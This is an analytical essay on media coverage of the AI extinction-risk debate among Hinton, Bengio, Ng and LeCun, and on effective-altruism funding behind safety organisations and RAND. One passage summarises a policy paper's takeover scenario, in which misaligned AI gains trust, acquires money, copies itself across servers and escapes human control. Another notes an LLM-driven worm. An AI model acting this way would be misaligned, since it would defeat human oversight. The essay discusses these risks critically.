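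The interview has the same problem as the list. VentureBeat introduced Cho as "prominent" and "highly regarded", and its headline relied on his standing as a leading researcher, as did Techzine's report on the interview. Cho warned readers against taking any one person's word on AI risk, but the coverage presented him as a big name who disagreed with other big names. It is hard to see how a news site could avoid this, because few people would click on an interview with someone whose standing they didn't know. Still, readers should discount Cho's opinion of the danger about as much as he wanted them to discount Hinton's.

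The interviewer's questions helped Cho make his case more than they tested it. After he said that extinction talk was "sucking the air out of the room", the interviewer asked why it was doing that, to the detriment of more immediate harms. Another question began with what the interviewer found "strange" about the effective altruist money behind such petitions. The interviewer did push back once, by asking what Cho would say to Hinton and Bengio, and his answer was the best part of the interview. No question addressed how a government should prepare for a danger whose probability is subjective. Cho might have had a good answer, because he spent half his time designing antibodies and drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech, and people in that industry make decisions under uncertainty all the time.

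### Four pioneers fall out

Five months later, VentureBeat reported the argument as a quarrel among four of the field's "godfathers", which is roughly the kind of story Cho had complained about. It was also the most balanced of these articles. It quoted Hinton and Bengio on one side and Ng and LeCun on the other, drawing on posts, newsletters and newspapers. The embedded posts by Hinton and LeCun no longer appear on the article's page, though the lines introducing them remain. Other outlets preserve what are probably the same posts.

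Ng started the exchange with an interview in the Australian Financial Review. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought the fear would lead to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions, not from "some startup in a garage".

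Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reprinted Hinton's reply to Ng. Hinton said that Ng was alleging a "big-tech conspiracy", and that his own departure from Google to speak freely was a data point against it. His departure is good evidence about Hinton, but it does not show that no company exaggerates the risk for profit, and Ng had not said that everyone who worried was part of a conspiracy.

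LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by getting open research and open models banned. In a 29 October post preserved by DailyAI, LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people trying to capture the regulators. Hinton also mocked the case for openness with the line Benzinga used as its title, *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*. The comparison is unfair to open models, which have many peaceful uses, but it does show that some technologies become more dangerous as more people get hold of them.

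The report blurs an important difference between the two sceptics by describing Ng and LeCun together as believing that the concerns are overblown "or even a conspiracy theory" that big companies use to consolidate power. It also puts the word "lying" in quotation marks as Ng's, though he may not have used it. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) has "lying" in its summary and "inflating" in its headline, while in the passages that other outlets quote from the interview, Ng talks of "creating fear". Creating fear on purpose for commercial advantage is still dishonest, so the charge is about the same.

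Ng was more careful in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch. He did not doubt that many worried people were sincere, but he said others had a financial incentive to spread fear, including individuals who want speaking fees, nonprofits that raise money to fight "phantoms", and legislators looking for campaign contributions. In *Existential risk?*, he had admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Several months later, he talked to people who were worried. They told him about bioweapons, and about an AI that might wipe out humanity without noticing, as people have wiped out other species. He found their answers "frustratingly vague", and said he could no more disprove them than prove that radio signals from Earth will not attract murderous aliens.

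LeCun thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. He thought a superiority complex led them to trust themselves, but not the general public, with AI, and to believe superhuman AI was imminent. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used", he wrote, although he had just joked that at least one big company, his employer Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat printed the two remarks one after the other without comment.

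The two accusations call for different evidence. If executives are lying, leaked emails or their private conduct could settle the question, and their warnings would be worthless. If they are sincere but mistaken, their motives are irrelevant, and the argument has to be about whether AI is dangerous. The danger could also be real even if the warnings are "inadvertently helping", since a true warning can still be useful to a lobbyist.

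*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had meanwhile set out the worried side's case. Its 24 authors included Russell, Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argue that companies are racing to build AI that can plan and act by itself, but nobody knows how to reliably give such systems the right goals. Some systems will therefore end up with bad goals, by accident or because a malicious person chose them. A capable system with bad goals could then gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers as computer worms already do. It might also gain control without plotting, because firms and armies that keep checking their machines' decisions will lose to competitors that don't. In the worst case, people would permanently lose control of AI, which could lead to extinction.

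This is less vague than what Ng heard in his conversations. Critics can dispute each step, and laboratories can test some of them, such as whether a model can copy itself or break into a computer. But it gives no probability for any step, so it does not answer Cho.

The paper calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". It recommends that regulators see powerful models before release, that companies be liable for harms they could have foreseen, and that governments be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Ng had called licensing dumb, although the paper would spare small, predictable models and academic research. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version published in Science in May 2024, adds that only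 an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It also proposes rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so people who disagree about the speed of progress could agree on the same law. Neither version explains why the share should be a third rather than, say, a tenth.

VentureBeat covered the proposals at some length in a separate article, *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton*, so its readers could learn about the worried side's programme that autumn. But its coverage left out two details that would have interested the AI ethics researchers. The October report on the quarrel shortened "safety and ethical use" to "AI safety". The separate article listed five of the paper's six research problems, omitting the sixth, on reducing bias and including the values of the many populations AI will affect. The authors had also written that dealing with present and future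 harms "is not a question of either/or". These details make the paper look much less like the work of a rival camp.

The four men seem to have stayed friends, and they posted photographs of themselves together at Hinton's retirement party. The argument continued into late November, when Marcus wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that Hinton had only an intuition that deep learning systems understand anything, and that LeCun had only "a hope" that everything would turn out all right.

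### What the four say in 2026

LeCun has left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building a different kind of AI. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", because a small proportion of high school students are depressed about them. Ng had a similar worry in 2023 about students who were put off AI careers. Neither gave figures. LeCun is now less generous about motives, and advises people to ignore the heads of AI companies because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. LeCun also has a vested interest, since his company needs investors to believe that today's models are not enough. His main fear has hardly changed. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* records his warning at the UN's Open Source Week that a handful of companies could end up controlling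 what everyone reads, which would harm culture and democracy.

Ng and Hinton shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reported that Ng still thought many of the fears were overstated and expected AI to widen people's jobs more than replace them. Hinton thought AI would be smarter than people at everything in "the next few to 20 years", then added, "probably less". R&D World reported that Hinton's example of something to worry about was a cheap new computer worm from University of Toronto research, which uses language models to look for fresh security flaws as it spreads. Dietterich had worried about similar cyberattacks in 2023. Ng acknowledged the risks but objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species.

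Bengio has distanced himself further from the labs. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and that October he signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

Hinton sounds more urgent and more practical than in 2023. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* takes its title from his November 2026 interview with the Guardian. According to Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, he denied in that interview being a catastrophist but thought AI could cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of power grids or financial systems. That month he handed the stage at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that both men warned that the time left to make AI safe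 was shrinking fast.

Hinton does not expect AI development to stop and does not think it should. In an interview on 6 October, summarised by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said there might be only a year or two left to prepare. He wanted companies to prove that a powerful model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must with a new medicine. The 2023 policy paper had already used medicine regulation as a model and put the burden of proof on developers, though the site presents this as a new position. Such a requirement would also amount to a licence, so he and Ng still disagree about licensing.

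## What did she report about the funders and beliefs behind the warnings?

Funding first came up in Goldman's 31 May 2023 report, in which Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that the organisations warning of existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, get their money by convincing donors that the danger is real. He did not doubt their sincerity. He said that researchers like him also have incentives, since they get grants by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will help science, medicine, the economy and national security.

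Dietterich's admission makes his argument fairer but weaker. If having to persuade a donor made people unreliable, his optimism would be as suspect as anyone's pessimism. He tried to distinguish the two sides by saying that the warnings were "extremely vague" while researchers had "delivered concrete advances". But people who work to prevent a disaster have little to show for it even when they succeed, and a useful technology can still turn out to be dangerous.

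In June, the interviewer asked Kyunghyun Cho about effective altruists who funded such petitions "behind the scenes". According to a note inserted into the question, the Center for AI Safety says it gets over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The funding was therefore not very secret, though few readers of the Statement on AI Risk would have looked it up. Cho told VentureBeat that he was not a fan of effective altruism, that the movement was "actually driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk", and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". He did not explain how the movement could have persuaded Hinton and Bengio.

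### Hendrycks and the four labs

In July, VentureBeat called Dan Hendrycks's appointment at xAI the clearest sign yet that four famous labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) were bringing x-risk ideas to the mainstream public. The article took most of its critics from VentureBeat's earlier coverage, reusing quotes from Hooker, Riedl and Cho from May and June. The main addition was a passage from a Wired article by Timnit Gebru, who argued that billionaires' money had shaped AI research in ways that harm marginalised people.

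The article then listed each lab's ties to effective altruism, and the evidence was much stronger for some labs than for others. Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists, and much of its start-up money came from wealthy people close to the movement, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, reportedly identified with the movement. Sam Altman had criticised effective altruism but also completed a course from 80,000 Hours, a careers programme that grew out of it. For xAI, the evidence was Hendrycks himself and Musk's remark that the writings of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, were "a close match for my philosophy". At DeepMind, two researchers called themselves effective altruists, Hassabis had spoken at the movement's conferences, and another scientist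 had appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

VentureBeat put an early investor and a podcast host under the same heading without distinguishing between them, although only the investor could influence a company. It listed no money from the movement at DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, yet DeepMind's head, Hassabis, also signed the Statement warning of extinction.

Hendrycks denied being an effective altruist. Scharfenberg (2023) reported his claim that he had only brushed up against the movement in a Boston Globe profile, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*. VentureBeat quoted the denial but added that he received Open Philanthropy money and had said that 80,000 Hours got him interested in AI safety. A later forum thread, *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, put his funding at $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, the charity linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's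 failed cryptocurrency exchange. One commenter, who had taken such money and attended the movement's conferences without becoming "an EA", thought Hendrycks was probably being honest.

That seems right, since a Catholic charity can fund a hospital without its surgeons becoming Catholic. But his own account of 80,000 Hours shows that the movement influenced him, and that matters much more to a reader of the Statement than whether he counts as a member.

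VentureBeat also wrote that Musk "played a key role in convincing AI leaders to sign" the Statement. It gave no source, and the claim is probably wrong. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that Musk's own name was missing on the day of release. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, the Statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to the major labs, where some employees signed. TIME reported that, around the time of the Statement, the center's newsletter criticised Musk's plan for a new AI company because it would intensify competition. Hendrycks then emailed an xAI employee to ask about safety, and he did not meet Musk until late in the hiring process. Musk could still have called a few lab heads himself, but it would be odd for him to recruit signatories to a text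 he had not signed. The writer may have been thinking of the pause letter.

### The column of 19 December 2023

Five months later, a VentureBeat columnist admitted to having partly missed a story. The previous week's article had been about protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. Anyone who steals that file has the whole model. The columnist had interviewed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two of the five authors of a report on the subject from the think tank RAND. The next day, Politico reported that RAND researchers had influenced the White House's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The columnist sighed, started searching, and found connections everywhere:

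- All five authors of the RAND report had strong ties to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy was among the donors behind both the report and Nevo's research centre.
- Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and one of the five, was also a trustee of Anthropic, on a body with the power to choose some of its board.
- Clinton had spoken at a security forum that the movement funded, and helped run a book club for security specialists sympathetic to it.
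- Open Philanthropy had given $100 million to a Georgetown University security think tank, where the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner was a director.
- Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

(The column called Karnofsky the grant-maker's chief executive. He had already moved to a job directing its AI strategy, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October.)

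Matheny's two positions matter most, whereas the book club shows only what Clinton likes to read about. Matheny headed the think tank, RAND, had co-written the report and held a post at the AI company. The original article therefore did not have two independent sources for the view that model weights needed better protection, although it seemed to. Readers who knew this would have treated the agreement between the company and the think tank as weaker evidence. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the post for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses whether he had a financial motive, but it does not make the sources independent.

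Nevo told the columnist that the connections should not surprise anyone. He said effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had worked in the field for long had probably met some. He found Politico's tone "conspiratorial". He also said that his centre had not been directly involved in the executive order or known about it, and that the order's provisions on model weights had already appeared in the White House's voluntary commitments, months before the RAND report.

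His point about timing is good, because a report cannot cause a policy that came first. But it applies only to his centre, and Politico's allegations were about RAND more broadly. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, his co-author on the weights report, had sent members of a network of policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final.

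Goldman then asked why the beliefs of people who guard AI systems should matter, when the world badly needs such people and already has too few security specialists. She answered that they would help shape policy for decades, and the public should know where they were coming from. An unnamed policy expert added that people in Washington did not usually think of AI as an area with ideological agendas, and that "they are wrong".

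This is a sound argument for disclosure. The original article could have mentioned Matheny's trusteeship and the source of the money in two sentences. But the column did not identify any false claim about stolen weights. It also described effective altruism as what "many call a cult-like group", which encouraged readers to judge the claims by their opinion of the people behind them.

### The sequel

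In January 2024, VentureBeat asked people outside the movement what they thought. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, did not believe large language models posed an existential threat. He thought effective altruists were wrong to assume they could put a number on the good they do, because this leads to "weird places", such as making as much money as possible and spending it all on AI risk. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, saw a mixture of "thoughtful attention to responsible use" and "less grounded fear-mongering". He doubted that model weights were the key thing bad actors needed.

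Both men ran competitors of Anthropic. VentureBeat reported this but did not address whether it might affect their opinion of a movement so closely tied to their rival, a strange omission in an article about interests. Their actions were also closer to Clinton's advice than their words were, since Cohere and AI21 both kept their weights secret, though for commercial reasons. Because all three companies already did this, the practical disagreement was mostly about what governments should require.

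Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, gave the best reason to doubt that the effective altruism movement had created Washington's concern about AI. He said that defence officials had been working on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong. His company, Gladstone AI, took no philanthropic money, but it sold AI testing to government, so he too stood to gain from concern about AI.

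Other interviews supported the case for disclosure. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the cybersecurity training company SANS, had heard of effective altruism but thought of it more as an ethical AI organisation. If someone in that job did not know about its focus on catastrophe, most readers would not either. RAND's Marek Posard, a military sociologist, publicly called the movement's philosophy a distraction, so the grants had evidently not stopped everyone there from criticising it. Ian Bremmer, the president of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, thought it wrong to attribute the push to secure model weights purely to "cynical business calculations". He objected to the reasoning, because once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant. This would be a problem even if the movement had no funding.

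### Does the funding discredit the warnings?

The funding behind a warning should be disclosed and is a reason to check the warning, but it cannot show that the warning is false. Tobacco companies paid for bad research on smoking, and better research exposed it. If Open Philanthropy paid for a report that says thieves could steal a model, someone still has to check whether that is true.

It also matters whether funders paid people to hold an opinion they would not otherwise have or supported people who already held it. The number of believers would shrink without the money only in the first case.

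Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Many people in that field might have done something else without the grants. Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained to Politico that the movement was reaching students early, when "viewpoints" get locked in for a long time. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) describes one student, Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped organise a campus AI safety group because the work seemed "really, really important". He sounds sincere, but that doesn't explain how he came to this view.

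On the other hand, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before the grant-making that Coefficient Giving describes. Grants also probably don't explain Hinton's fear, given how he left Google. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. That money helped pay for the organisation, but not for the opinions of the hundreds of people with careers elsewhere whose signatures it collected.

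A funder can change what politicians hear without changing anyone's mind. If ten out of a hundred AI specialists fear extinction and a donor pays only those ten to work in Washington, a senator's staff might meet almost none of the others. Politico described something similar. Open Philanthropy funded more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called Horizon. According to a 2022 document, the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity". Horizon denied screening for belief in long-term AI risk, and Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns.

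Readers should therefore give less weight to how many funded people in Washington repeat a warning, but as much weight as before to their arguments. VentureBeat's articles were useful for judging how much those numbers matter, but much less useful for judging the arguments.

### Later reporting at Fortune and Ground Level AI

At Fortune, Goldman kept writing about these people and their money, usually with more specific facts. She reported in November 2024 that critics had accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over SB 1047, a California safety bill he had helped to draft. He had invested in Gray Swan, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and critics said the bill would require companies to use such tools. He responded that he would sell his stake. This reporting is much stronger evidence of a conflict than a careers course, because it identifies a law, a company and a way he could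 profit.

Mathews and Goldman (2025) revealed in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the field's largest funder, had quietly joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its own models. His wife ran the company with her brother, Karnofsky's former roommate.

That October, Goldman covered a case in which a powerful company used suspicions about funding against its critics. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on a later California safety law, SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors such as Musk were behind the group. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a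 brief supporting part of Musk's lawsuit against the company. But it also demanded the private communications of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs another watchdog group, said he would have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish". It is fair to ask who funds a small group, but demanding to know everyone it has talked to can frighten it into silence.

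In April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home, Goldman wrote about two protest groups in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Both groups condemned the attack. She mentioned in a parenthesis that the Future of Life Institute was Pause AI's largest single funder, but the article was mostly about whether extinction warnings can lead to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of both groups, thought that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. Holly Elmore of Pause AI US responded at length.

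Ground Level AI has a different focus. Its central question is "What happens when AI meets the real world?", and its subjects include data centres, business use, security and policy (Roush, 2026, *Goldman launches Ground Level AI*).

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and now raises and directs money from many donors, although Moskovitz and Tuna remain its main partners. By then it had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put its spending on AI safety research at $336 million, less than a tenth of that total. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety, while super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack the safety movement as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

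Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could bring much more money to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times the total Coefficient Giving has ever given. If a large share goes to AI safety, many of the people warning about AI will depend on donors who made their fortunes building it.
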